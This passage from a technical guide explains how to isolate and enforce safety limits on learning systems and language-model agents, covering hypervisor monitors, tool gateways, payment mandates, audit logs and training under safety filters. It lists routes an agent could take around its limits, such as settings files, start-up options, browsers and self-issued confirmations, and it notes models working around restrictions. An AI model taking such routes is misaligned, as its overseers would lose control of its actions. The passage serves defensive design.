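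The trusted part is much larger than those 24 rules. It includes the core of the operating system, the software that traces each command, the temporary file system, the network proxy, Lean itself, and the code that translates observed events into the terms the rules use. The proof does not cover that translation. If the translation misses a file transfer, the rules will be applied correctly but to the wrong action. Sistla and colleagues therefore tested the translation separately with randomly generated sequences of file operations.

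### Six ways to isolate the check

| Where the check runs | What it withstands | What can still defeat it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate function in the same program | Bad proposals | Any other code in the program that alters the function or its data | Almost none |
| Separate process | Crashes and memory errors in the learner's program | A learner with permission to stop the process or edit its files | A short message for each action |
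| Separate account or credential | Attempts to edit the limits or use the equipment directly | A fault in the operating system, or a key left where the learner can read it | Managing accounts and keys |
| Separate virtual machine | Takeover of the learner's whole operating system | A fault in the software that divides the machine, or a mistake in its settings | Setup work, processor time and some delay |
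| Separate computer | Failure or takeover of the learner's computer | A network connection that can change the limits, or a shared sensor or power supply | More hardware, weight and power |
| Hardware interlock | Any software fault | Wear, bad wiring, or people who remove or bypass it | Suits only simple limits and is hard to change |

The separate function is common because it is easy to write. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe a system in which an agent may request actions but may not change the policy or issue approvals. An ordinary Python program enforces this boundary, but they warn that it does not isolate arbitrary Python code. The boundary is therefore sound only if the agent cannot run its own code inside that program, and many language-model agents write and run code as part of their work.

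For most software agents, the easiest good way to prevent the agent from changing or bypassing the limits is to give the limit layer a separate account and credential. The limit layer's account owns the limit file, and the layer holds the only key that the broker accepts. The agent runs under another account and can only submit requests.

The operating system can also apply rules to everything an agent's programs do. *ActPlane* (2026) measured the slowdown from one such system with 32 active rules. Replaying 68 agent actions took 1.9 percent longer, and building the Linux kernel, a much heavier test, took 6.5 percent longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4 percent. No action matched a rule in these tests, so the figures exclude the overhead of handling a violation.

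Isolation does not help if actions take another route, as Knight Capital's orders did.

### A pendulum and a rover with two virtual machines

A *hypervisor* divides one computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system, memory and devices. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, used one to prevent a neural network from directly controlling two real machines. The network ran under Linux in one virtual machine. The other virtual machine contained the safety monitor and the fallback controller, and only that one could read the safety sensors and drive the motors.

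One machine was a pendulum that has to balance upright on the end of a rotating arm. The monitor describes its condition by four numbers, the angles and speeds of the arm and the pendulum, which form the vector *x*. It then computes an instability index,

*x*ᵀ*Px*,

where the matrix *P* describes the fallback's recoverable region. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network once it falls below 0.1. In the demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum, the network's response made it less stable, and the fallback brought it back.

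The monitor also checks that the network's outputs arrive on time. The pendulum needs a command every 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 measurements, sending the readings to the network and getting an output back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest output arrived only about 0.02 milliseconds before the deadline, so a larger network would need a faster processor or more reliance on the fallback.

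The monitor tested the pendulum's current state, although Nesti and colleagues say that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. They left out the prediction because time and computing power were limited, and because testing only the current state caused no problems in their experiments.

The other machine was a wheeled rover that drove a 20-metre course through corridors. Its monitor used distances from a laser sensor. As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1 metre per second, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

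The researchers then simulated an attack on the network's virtual machine by doubling its speed commands, which raised the maximum from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more, and the monitor slowed it several times near the walls, but it finished the course without a safety stop.

The test also showed a gap in the separation, because the safety of the side distance limits depended partly on a speed cap in the learner's own software. The researchers had set these limits closer than the front ones because wider limits would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this safe partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack removed that cap. The rover did not crash, but one of the reasons for considering the closer limits safe no longer held.

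The experiments show that the monitor can handle bad commands, but they do not test the hypervisor's isolation because the attack included no attempt to cross from one virtual machine to the other. Three of the seven researchers have financial ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

The arrangement took considerable work because each device had to belong to one virtual machine, so the team had to divide the rover's laser sensor, motors, camera and internet connection between the available ports. The pendulum's safety side needed only one processor core and a small operating system, while the rover's needed two cores and ran Linux with ROS 2, a large robotics package that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The rover's monitor was isolated, but it was far too large for anyone to examine completely. Two separate computers would have avoided the shared processor, but duplicate hardware is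 a problem in vehicles with little spare room or power.

### What happens when safety depends on the same software

A hardware interlock can look redundant while the software works. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation found that the previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The designers of the Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection.

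The Therac-25's software checked the position of a part that shapes the beam, but it skipped this check on every 256th pass, when the counter that controlled the check rolled over to zero. The Therac-20's software shared a different fault with the Therac-25, but on the Therac-20 it only blew fuses, because the hardware prevented an overdose. The Therac-25 had no learning component, but its history is relevant to anyone considering removing an outer limit because the learner seldom reaches it.

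For process plants such as refineries, the international standard IEC 61511 distinguishes the control system, which runs the plant, from the safety system, which shuts it down. The safety system must be independent enough that a failure of the control system does not compromise it. The two may sometimes share a device, but only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

A short calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose the control system lets the pressure rise too high once every ten years, and the safety system fails on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous pressure occurs about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose the two share a computer, and one in ten control failures also disables the safety system. The yearly rate becomes

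0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109,

or about once in 92 years. Improving the safety system's own reliability would hardly change this figure, because the shared failures dominate it.

A separate computer can also lose its independence through its network connection. In 2017 attackers used software called Triton to reach and alter the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down, which exposed the attack. Such controllers have a physical key switch that can block new programs, but at this plant it was set to allow them. A reviewer should therefore check both that the switch exists and that it is set to block new programs.

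### Checks between a language model and its tools

Many language-model agents still have their limits in the prompt. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents. The developers typically wrote prompts stating what the agent should and should not do, but eight worried that agents would break these policies, and one said such constraints "are not really constraints."

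A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn that text into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the *harness*. It passes the model's requests to tools, such as a file system or a payment service, and returns the results. A builder can put a limit layer on this path, preferably outside the harness if the agent can change the harness.

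Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway of this kind. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that the gateway blocks every tool request by default, and that security and compliance teams can write rules permitting particular requests under stated conditions without touching the agent's code. If somebody adds a tool to the gateway but forgets to write a rule for it, the tool stays blocked. The gateway cannot check tools that the agent reaches by another path.

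Other systems also track where information came from. CaMeL, a 2025 design, derives the agent's plan from the user's request alone, so text in a web page cannot add a step. It then runs the plan in a restricted program that records the origin of each value. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), CaMeL completes 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in their data.

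*ConfGuard* monitors agents that plan industrial maintenance. It tests whether a value is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the equipment. A reading can come from an approved source and still be physically impossible, so a plant could use this check alongside one that tracks where readings come from.

A monitor can also postpone its decision. *Kairos* (2026) describes one that runs on the host computer and can hold an action before releasing it. This is useful when, for example, the monitor can't yet determine whether a user authorised an email. If the monitor later refuses the action, it must notify the agent, or the agent will continue as if the email had been sent. Holding a trading order is riskier because the price may change during the delay.

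### Credentials and spending mandates

An agent's credentials can restrict its actions even when no policy check runs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs, for a limited time, with caps on the size and speed of transactions. In a trading agent, the part that reads news might have a read-only key, and the limit layer might have a key that can trade but cannot withdraw money.

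A reviewer has to test the agent's credential, because it may allow more than the written policy does. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the agent's credential allows it to write.

For purchases, the credential can contain the limit. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in 2025, uses digitally signed permissions called *mandates*. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) describes them as narrow in scope, with an expiry time. A person might sign a mandate for a flight costing up to $200, valid until Friday. If the agent changed the limit to $2,000, the signature would no longer match, and the seller could reject the payment.

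*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that the protocol has one mode for when the user is present and another for when the user authorises the agent in advance and leaves. Either the user or a trusted company that provides the agent holds the signing key. The agent must never be able to use that key freely, or it could write its own mandates. Someone also has to record which mandates the agent has used, because a valid signature does not show whether a payment has already gone through.

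### What the checks cost

Fixed rules usually add little delay, but checks that call another language model can take longer than the action itself. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compares the two. *ToolFence* (2026) uses fixed rules for expected requests and a model for the rest, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a second model to check whether an agent follows company policy.

| System | What does the checking | Measured time |
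|---|---|---|
| *Agent-Sentry*, fixed checks only | Rules or a small classifier | Less than 0.01 s per run |
| *Agent-Sentry*, full system | Fixed checks, with a language model judging 3.1 percent of actions | 0.07 s per run |
| *Agent-Sentry*, model only | A language model judging every action | 2.4 s per run |
| *ToolFence* | Fixed rules, with model review of unexpected requests | 10.3 s per task, compared with 6.3 s unprotected |
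| CaMeL, as measured by *ToolFence* | A restricted program that tracks origins | 81.7 s per task, compared with 6.3 s unprotected |
| *PolicyGuard* | A second language model | 13 to 45 s added per task |

The systems ran different tasks on different models, so only figures from the same test are directly comparable. Even so, the results favour fixed rules for quantities that software can measure, and a model only for the few requests that need interpretation. A limit on the trading agent's exposure, for example, needs no model. Delay is a bigger obstacle than cost, as *PolicyGuard*'s checks added only about one cent to the cost of each simulated airline task.

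Another drawback is that *Tether* wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. In 50 of these, the agent had edited a protected file although its task did not call for it, so an owner might have wanted the block anyway. In another 17, a broad search opened confidential files, and the monitor treated them as read. At the 4.7 percent rate, an owner whose agent does 20 jobs a day would have to sort out about one wrongly blocked job a day.

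### Confirmations that an agent can give itself

Some systems require confirmation before an action but let the agent supply it. In the broker tastytrade's interface for agents, for example, the agent submits a trial version of the order, receives a token, and then has 60 seconds to send the token back with the real order. Wang and Saxena point out that this only confirms that two requests from the same agent match. It can catch a careless error, but an agent that has settled on a bad order will confirm it.

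In one survey, seven of the 26 options-trading systems had a gate that the agent could clear, that was off by default, or that a documented setting could remove. None of these gates is a separate limit. Having a second copy of the same model approve orders is only slightly better if the first copy writes everything the second one reads.

A real confirmation needs a channel that the agent does not control, such as an app on the owner's phone. Wang and Saxena recommend that the confirmation show the maximum loss as the broker calculates it and include a *digest* of the order, which is a short code computed from the full text. If the agent changes ten contracts to a hundred after the owner approves, the digest no longer matches and the broker rejects the order.

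Each approval should also work only once. Shivakumar and colleagues use a permit that covers one exact request, and the system cancels it before carrying out the action. An agent cannot reuse the permit for a second email or attach it to an edited one. If the action fails, the agent needs a new permit, because the email may have been sent even if the mail server reported an error.

### Indirect routes around a limit

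An agent that cannot send a forbidden order may still be able to change the conditions under which the check runs. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions models that used misconfigured test environments.

An agent without access to the limit layer's code may still be able to change a settings file or restart the program with different options. In one open-source trading connector that Wang and Saxena examined, a documented start-up option removes the human approval step. The account that runs the agent should therefore not be able to start, stop or update the limit layer.

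The limit layer should get holdings from the broker rather than from the agent, because an error in the agent's report can make a $70,000 position look like $40,000. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a rule that allows emails only to the address in a company directory. If somebody has altered the directory, the monitor will apply the rule correctly and still approve the wrong address.

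An agent can bypass a cap on its order tool if it can also log in to the broker's website through a browser, run a script, or pass the task to another agent with wider permissions. A builder can find these routes by listing everything that can change the account or machine, instead of starting from the tools the agent is supposed to use.

*Persuading the approver.* People often decide based on a summary the agent wrote, which may be honest and still omit the one fact that matters. The limit layer should build the approval screen from the request itself. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues also suggest measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A tester can occasionally insert a deliberately wrong proposal and intercept it if a reviewer approves it. If reviewers accept nearly everything immediately, the system is in practice running without human approval.

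Automatically written rules give the learner another way to influence its limits. In *Trident* (2026), one language model plans the task and another writes the policy. The policy model receives the user's request, a basic policy and descriptions of the tools, but never the planner's requests. If it did, a malicious web page could influence the planner's requests and, through them, the rules meant to contain the planner.

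### How people should change a limit

Limits have to change when an account grows or a machine gets new brakes. A safe procedure for raising the trading agent's exposure cap from $50,000 to $75,000 could work as follows.

1. Someone other than the agent makes the request and gives a reason. The agent may suggest a change, but its suggestion has no effect on the running system.
2. A second person, who does not report to the agent's developers, reviews it. For a private owner, this could be a broker who requires a separate login.
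3. The software records the old value, the new value, the reason, the time and both names.
4. The new cap takes effect the next trading day, and either person can cancel it before then.

The delay matters most when someone has made a mistake or acted under pressure, because it gives a colleague time to notice. Reductions should normally apply at once. But if the agent already holds $50,000 of shares and the owner lowers the cap to $30,000, the layer should first block new purchases rather than force an immediate sale.

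The agent must not be able to rewrite the record. ARM links its log entries with digests:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where *H* computes the digest. Changing an old entry changes every digest after it. Somebody who controls the whole log could still recompute them all, so the operator should regularly save the latest digest on another system.

Reviewers also need to examine how a new rule interacts with the existing ones. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The software searches its permissions in order and finds the one for B first. Someone then widens that permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, the software uses up the widened permission and leaves only the one for A. The agent can no longer delete B, as the original rules allowed, but it can delete A a second time, which they prohibited.

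Their program checks whether a revised set of permissions still allows every sequence of actions that the old one did. The researchers tested it on 51 revisions they wrote, and it approved all 21 that preserved the existing work and none of the 30 that did not. The program checks whether the permissions are still useful, not whether they are safe. For example, raising an email quota from one to two preserves all existing work, but it also lets the agent send a second email when the task called for only one.

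Permissions can also grow even if no number in the limit file changes. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues argue that new credentials, new kinds of action or the removal of a control should normally cancel an earlier safety approval. If someone connects the trading agent to a second brokerage account, a $50,000 cap on the first account no longer limits the agent's total exposure, so adding the account needs the same review as raising the cap.

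## Training the learner beneath the limits

A learner improves by connecting its actions with their results, and a limit layer interferes with this. If the trading agent proposes an exposure of $60,000 and the layer reduces it to $50,000, the resulting profit or loss comes from a position the agent did not choose, but the training program still has to record something for that step.

A team can avoid the problem by training without the layer and adding it afterwards, but the finished policy may then work badly with it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a policy trained without regard to its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, and the repeated overrides make the system switch back and forth. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in performance on a simulated car rewarded for circling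 quickly inside a boundary. A policy trained through the paper's filter had a return of 19.2, compared with 9.0 for a policy trained without the filter and corrected by it afterwards.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways for a layer to keep unsafe actions from the equipment.

- *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the learner chooses, as a pre-shield does.
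- *Replacement* swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action that need not resemble it, such as a random safe action or the fallback controller's choice.
- *Projection* swaps an unsafe proposal for the nearest safe action, as most safety filters do.

With masking, the system carries out the action the learner chose, so the record of the step is accurate. Replacement and projection can change that action, and the learner gets no information about the correction unless the training program supplies it.

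The methods also change which actions the learner gets to try. Suppose the trading agent can choose among five levels of exposure, the cap is $50,000, and the fallback is to hold nothing. The table shows the percentage of the time that the system would actually take each level of exposure.

| Exposure | Agent's proposals | Projection | Random replacement | Fallback replacement | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
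| $0 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 25 |
| $25,000 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| $50,000 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| $75,000 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Projection concentrates experience on the boundary of the safe set. Here 80 percent of the agent's experience comes from holding exactly $50,000, so it learns little about whether a smaller position would do better. Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting a few unsafe proposals in a row onto the boundary could leave very few safe actions for the next step. Because projected actions lie on the boundary, small rounding errors can also put them just outside the limit.

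Random replacement spreads the agent's experience over all the safe actions, which helps exploration but makes it harder for the agent to use what it has already learned. With fallback replacement, this agent mostly learns what happens when it holds nothing. Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the safe actions, so the agent is still twice as likely to choose $50,000 as $25,000.

Masking is simple when the actions form a short list. For a continuous quantity, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the full range of proposals to fit the safe range. If a car can steer up to 30 degrees either way but only up to 10 is safe, a proposal of 15 degrees becomes 5. But a proposal of 6 degrees, which was already safe, becomes 2. Their version also requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, so it would not work when an obstacle is on one side of the car.

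### Four ways to record a corrected step

Suppose the agent proposes a $60,000 position, the layer executes only $50,000, and the price then rises by 1 percent, earning $500. Suppose also that the training program can charge a penalty of 2 cents for each dollar the layer removed, or $200. Krasowski and colleagues describe four possible records.

| What the program credits | Recorded exposure | Recorded reward |
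|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | $60,000 | $500 |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | $60,000 | $300 |
| The executed action | $50,000 | $500 |
| Both | $60,000 and $50,000 | $300 and $500 |

The first record correctly describes what happens when the agent *proposes* $60,000 while the layer is in place. It becomes misleading if someone later reads it as the value of *holding* $60,000, because a position of that size would have earned $600. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the *critic*, the network that estimates the value of actions, on the executed action, because otherwise the critic attributes results to actions that never took place.

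The choice affects what the agent proposes next. Under the first scheme, every proposal above the cap earns the same as a proposal of $50,000, so training does not push the agent to lower its proposals, as the penalty does. Under the third scheme, the agent has no records of exposures above the cap. If its network has learned that profit rises with exposure, the agent may estimate that $60,000 would earn $600 and keep proposing it.

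The best scheme also depends on the learning algorithm. An *on-policy* algorithm, such as PPO, learns from actions chosen by its current policy, and its updates use the probability that the policy assigned to each action. The policy might almost never have chosen the action that the layer executed, so recording that action can distort the update. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from stored actions regardless of what chose them, so recording the executed action causes less trouble. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and crediting the executed action alone only when the algorithm is off-policy.

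### The Krasowski benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared these choices on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, and holding a quadrotor drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone moved only in a vertical plane, which reduced its state to six variables. The researchers trained two versions of PPO, one choosing from a list of actions and the other from a continuous range. They also trained the off-policy algorithms deep Q-networks (DQN), twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) and soft actor-critic (SAC). They repeated each setup with ten random starting points and gave every layer the same precomputed safe set.

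The table gives results for the finished quadrotor policies with continuous actions. Returns closer to zero are better, and the intervention rate is the share of steps in which the layer changed the action.

| Layer | Action credited | PPO return | PPO interventions | TD3 return | TD3 interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Proposed | −0.39 | 23% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Random replacement | Proposed, with penalty | −0.28 | 10% | −0.21 | 13% |
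| Random replacement | Executed | −0.43 | 86% | −0.18 | 7% |
| Random replacement | Both | −0.36 | 41% | −0.21 | 6% |
| Projection | Proposed | −0.31 | 47% | −0.25 | 26% |
| Projection | Proposed, with penalty | −0.33 | 44% | −0.22 | 26% |
| Projection | Executed | −0.44 | 68% | −0.21 | 28% |
| Projection | Both | −0.39 | 57% | −0.21 | 28% |

No policy with a layer violated the safety limits. Without a layer, continuous PPO had a violation rate of 94 percent and a return of −0.86, while TD3 had a violation rate of 95 percent and a return of −0.90. But the version of PPO that chose from a list had no violations in its final tests without a layer, and its return of −0.11 matched the best result for that algorithm with a layer. A learner without a layer can therefore perform well, but this is not guaranteed.

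The two kinds of algorithm performed differently under random replacement. When the program credited the executed action, the layer had to correct PPO in 86 percent of steps but TD3 in only 7 percent.

Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement had higher returns during training than projection or masking. Adding a penalty gave the highest returns and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, although it did not help in every case. Masking was the best method for TD3, with a return of −0.16, but one of the worst for continuous PPO, with −0.43. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a team already has a suitable filter, because small numerical errors sometimes left the program unable to find a safe action.

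A penalty can also make the learner perform worse. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shielded learners in a grid world with a moving obstacle, and the only one to find the best path was one they did not penalise. A trading agent could avoid every penalty by never buying shares. Both benchmark tasks involve staying near a single point, so their rankings may not apply to driving or trading, where the best action is often close to a limit.

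### Whether the layer lowers the best possible return

Oh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a filter does not reduce the return that training can eventually reach. They treat the filter as part of the environment that responds to the learner's proposed action, which is the same as crediting that action without a penalty.

A perfect filter never changes a safe action, so every safe policy works the same with the filter as without it. The filter also ensures that the system carries out only safe actions, whatever the learner proposes. The filtered system therefore allows all safe behaviours and no others, which proves that its best return equals that of the best safe policy.

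The theorem requires a perfect filter, meaning one that intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The filter must also stay the same over time, and training must start from safe states. A stricter filter can greatly reduce the reward the learner earns. With Goodall and Belardinelli's filter, the learner missed most of the available reward on the moving-pole task. The theorem also does not establish how long training will take.

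Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated car tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five training runs each. Their stronger filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback that tried to stop the car, and it allowed no violations during training. A weaker filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than unfiltered CPO or SAC. With either filter, the final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

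On the circling task, the stronger filter also made learning faster. The reward encourages the car to go fast near the wall, and an unfiltered learner often crosses the wall, which ends its run. The benefit was smaller when the car had to reach a goal, because many direct routes were already safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a filter led to faster training and higher average rewards for a drifting car.

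Newer work applies the same approach to much more complicated machines. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk without entering protected areas, such as the space around a person. It stayed out of them in 99.95 percent of 4,096 runs, compared with 80 percent for a policy that ignored the protected areas, and kept 97 percent of that policy's return. But the filter is itself a neural network, so these results don't guarantee that the robot will always stay out.

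### ProSh and a budget for average cost

Some systems learn the shield along with the policy. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes one that needs no model of the environment. The learner begins each run with a budget for expected cost and assigns part of it to each action it might take. A separate critic estimates the lowest future cost that could follow each action. If the learner's plan would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in the safest action by the critic's estimate.

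Suppose the remaining budget is 10, the learner's plan has an expected cost of 16, and the safest action has an expected cost of 4. Ignoring discounting, the probability of switching to the safest action is

λ = (16 − 10)/(16 − 4) = 0.5.

The average is then 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 10. The shield corrects the probabilities before the program picks an action. The training update accounts for this correction, so the learner can learn how its choices affect the mixture.

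This allows useful risks that a stricter shield would forbid, but it limits the average and not the cost of each run. Even the average depends on the critic. If Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor for costs, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to

2Δ/(1 − γ).

With an error of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the excess could reach 20, twice the budget in the example. Nobody can easily measure a neural network's largest error over all possible states and actions, so this formula does not give an owner a usable upper bound.

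The test results were better than this bound might suggest. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with five other methods on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs each. ProSh stayed within its cost limit throughout training on two speed-limit tasks, and after a short initial period on two circling tasks. On the two tasks that involved reaching a goal among hazards, its average cost was below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. ProSh also received less reward on these two tasks than CPO and FOCOPS, which exceeded the limit. Sauté was safer than ProSh on them but received almost no reward.

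### Shielding whole manoeuvres

A shield with a short look-ahead can miss a danger, as the crossroads task showed. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) checks whole manoeuvres (called *options* in reinforcement learning), such as "drive to the next intersection on the left".

Their program learns from experience how likely each manoeuvre is to stay safe throughout. If *p* is the probability that the current step is safe and β is the probability that the manoeuvre then ends, the estimate moves towards

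*p* × [β + (1 − β) × estimated safety of the rest].

The shield then multiplies the learner's probability of choosing each manoeuvre by its estimated safety, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the learner chooses a route with an estimated safety of 10 percent with probability 0.8, and a route with an estimated safety of 100 percent with probability 0.2. After the correction, it takes the dangerous route 29 percent of the time. This works like a softer form of masking, which makes danger less likely but does not enforce a hard limit.

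Ascari and colleagues tested the method on two simulated street maps, where some routes were unsafe during school hours. On the smaller map, the vehicle had a 30 percent chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it could not always stop in time. When the researchers trained the safety estimates in advance, the method reduced violations during training by 98 percent compared with a shield that checked single steps. The reduction was 75 percent when the program learned the estimates along with the policy. On real equipment, an owner would also have to count any violations that occurred while the equipment collected data for the advance training.

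On the larger map, learners that chose single steps never reached the goal, with or without a shield. The new method solved the task, and even when it learned its safety estimates during training, it had 83 percent fewer violations than a Lagrangian method that used the same manoeuvres. The method used hand-written manoeuvres and assumed correct safety rules and perfect sensors, so the tests do not show how well it handles errors in the rules or sensors.

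### Whether the learner comes to rely on the layer

The theorem by Oh and colleagues also shows how dependence can arise. Suppose the best permitted exposure is $50,000. An agent that always proposes $50,000 and one that always proposes $100,000 earn the same while the cap is in force, so both are optimal. If the layer fails, the second agent invests the whole account.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained under a filter may come to rely on it. In an extreme case, the backup controller ran Goodall and Belardinelli's hopping robot at every step.

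The usual reply is that the layer stays in place after training, so the learner never has to act alone. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes this position for robots that compete in a touchdown game. It pairs each policy with the same filter in training and in use, so the policy can learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Overrides often interrupt useful behavior, so the learner has an incentive to avoid them even without a penalty. In the drifting-car study, the filter made large corrections early in training and much smaller ones later.

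This reply is convincing as long as the layer works, but layers can fail. Suppose a layer is out of action for one hour in every 10,000. A learner that breaches a limit in every unprotected hour would cause a breach about once every 10,000 hours, while one that does so in only one of every 100 unprotected hours would cause a breach about once every million hours. This assumes that the layer does not fail in the same conditions that confuse the learner. Reducing the learner's dependence on the layer is therefore worthwhile even for an owner who never intends to remove it.

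The direct way to measure how much the learner depends on the layer is to switch the layer off in a simulator. When Phan and colleagues did this with their rover's fallback, the retrained network made far fewer unrecoverable proposals than the original.

*CBF-RL* (2025) goes further by training a policy that is meant to work without a filter once training ends. During training, a filter corrects the policy's actions and an extra reward term encourages safer ones. A real humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. This shows that a policy can learn to avoid danger while a filter protects it. But the training does not give the robot a limit that holds in unfamiliar situations, where a filter would be most useful.

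Comparisons with an ordinary unfiltered policy do not show what a protected learner would do if it lost its protective layer. The unfiltered policies in the Krasowski benchmark and the humanoid walking test were separate learners, trained without protection.

The intervention rate is easier to measure, and an owner can record it during normal use. In the quadrotor tests, the list-based version of PPO had an intervention rate that rounded to zero under random replacement with a penalty. But a low rate describes only the states that the protected system visits, and without the layer, one uncorrected mistake could take the system into a state it has never visited.

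### What to check after retraining

Retraining the policy does not affect the guarantee of a filter based on a known model. Oh and colleagues note that a team can compute such a filter once and use it for any number of policies, as long as the system's behaviour and the definition of failure stay the same. Zhang and colleagues' filter is learned, so they still had to test whether it could be reused. They trained a new policy on the car task under the finished filter, and it earned 18.5, compared with 19.2 for the original policy, with no violations.

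Other things do need checking after each retraining:

- *Performance with the layer on.* A new policy may earn less, or spend more of its time at the boundary.
- *The intervention rate.* An increase could mean that training has gone wrong or that the policy has found a strategy that depends on corrections.
- *Behaviour with the layer off*, in simulation, if the owner counts on the learner as a second line of defence.
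- *Timing and format.* A larger network may miss its deadline, and a new version may express its proposals in different units.
- *Any part of the layer that learned from the old policy's behaviour.* A threshold calibrated on the old policy's unsafe proposals may not suit the new one.

The last check depends on what changed. In Ascari and colleagues' system, the true safety of a manoeuvre does not depend on how often the learner chooses it, so the team can retrain the learner to choose differently without redefining the safety estimates. But if someone changes how the vehicle carries out a left turn, the old estimate for left turns no longer applies.

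A learned filter can also get worse as the policy improves, because a careful policy produces few unsafe examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep old ones and sometimes let a backup controller drive, to collect experience the main policy would not provide. Without the backup controller's data, the share of safe runs on the car task fell from 100 to 97.7 percent.

When the owner changes the layer, they should also check the learner, even if nobody has retrained it. Suppose the owner raises the trading agent's cap from $50,000 to $75,000. The agent has often proposed $60,000, and its training program scored those proposals using the results of $50,000 positions. The layer will now execute the full $60,000, although the agent has never held a position that large.

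## What the limits do not stop

A limit layer can work as designed while the system does serious harm, because it controls only the quantities that someone chose to limit and that it can measure. It can also fail at the same time as the learner if both depend on the same faulty sensor or record.

### Causes of failure and what a limit still bounds

The table assumes that the layer is isolated, so the learner can neither change it nor act without it.

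| Cause | What the limit still bounds | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random learner error | The size of each action, and of many together if the layer keeps a running total | Mistakes smaller than the limit |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Quantities that the layer still measures correctly | Poor decisions within the limits, and dangers that no rule covers |
| A badly chosen reward | The limited quantities, however much reward lies beyond them | Harm that earns reward and that no limit measures |
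| A manipulated learner | Amounts, rates and recipients | Permitted actions that serve the attacker |
| A learner pursuing another goal | The same quantities | Slow or unmeasured harm, and any gap the learner finds in the rules |
| A wrong limit | The wrong number or quantity | Whatever the right limit would have stopped |
| False measurements | Only what the layer can confirm from another source | Actions that look permitted and are not |
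| A wrong model of the world | Proposed values, such as the size of an order | Actions whose effects are worse than the model predicts |
| Many systems acting together | Each system's own contribution | The combined effect |

Random errors, unfamiliar conditions, bad rewards, manipulation and unwanted goals all reach the risk-limit layer as bad proposals from the learning component. A $50,000 cap blocks a $60,000 position whatever the cause. But a wrong limit, a false measurement or a wrong model is a fault in the layer itself, and isolating the layer from the learning component does not correct it.

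The cause also affects how often the system finds a gap. Suppose the layer wrongly permits one harmful action in 10,000. A learner that errs at random will seldom propose that action, but one that earns extra reward from it, or that an attacker is steering towards it, may propose it every time.

### Harm within the limits

The trading agent's daily loss limit of $2,000 does not stop it from losing $40,000, or 40 percent of the $100,000 account, over 20 trading days. A second loss limit of $6,000 over any 20 trading days would stop it after three days of losing $2,000.

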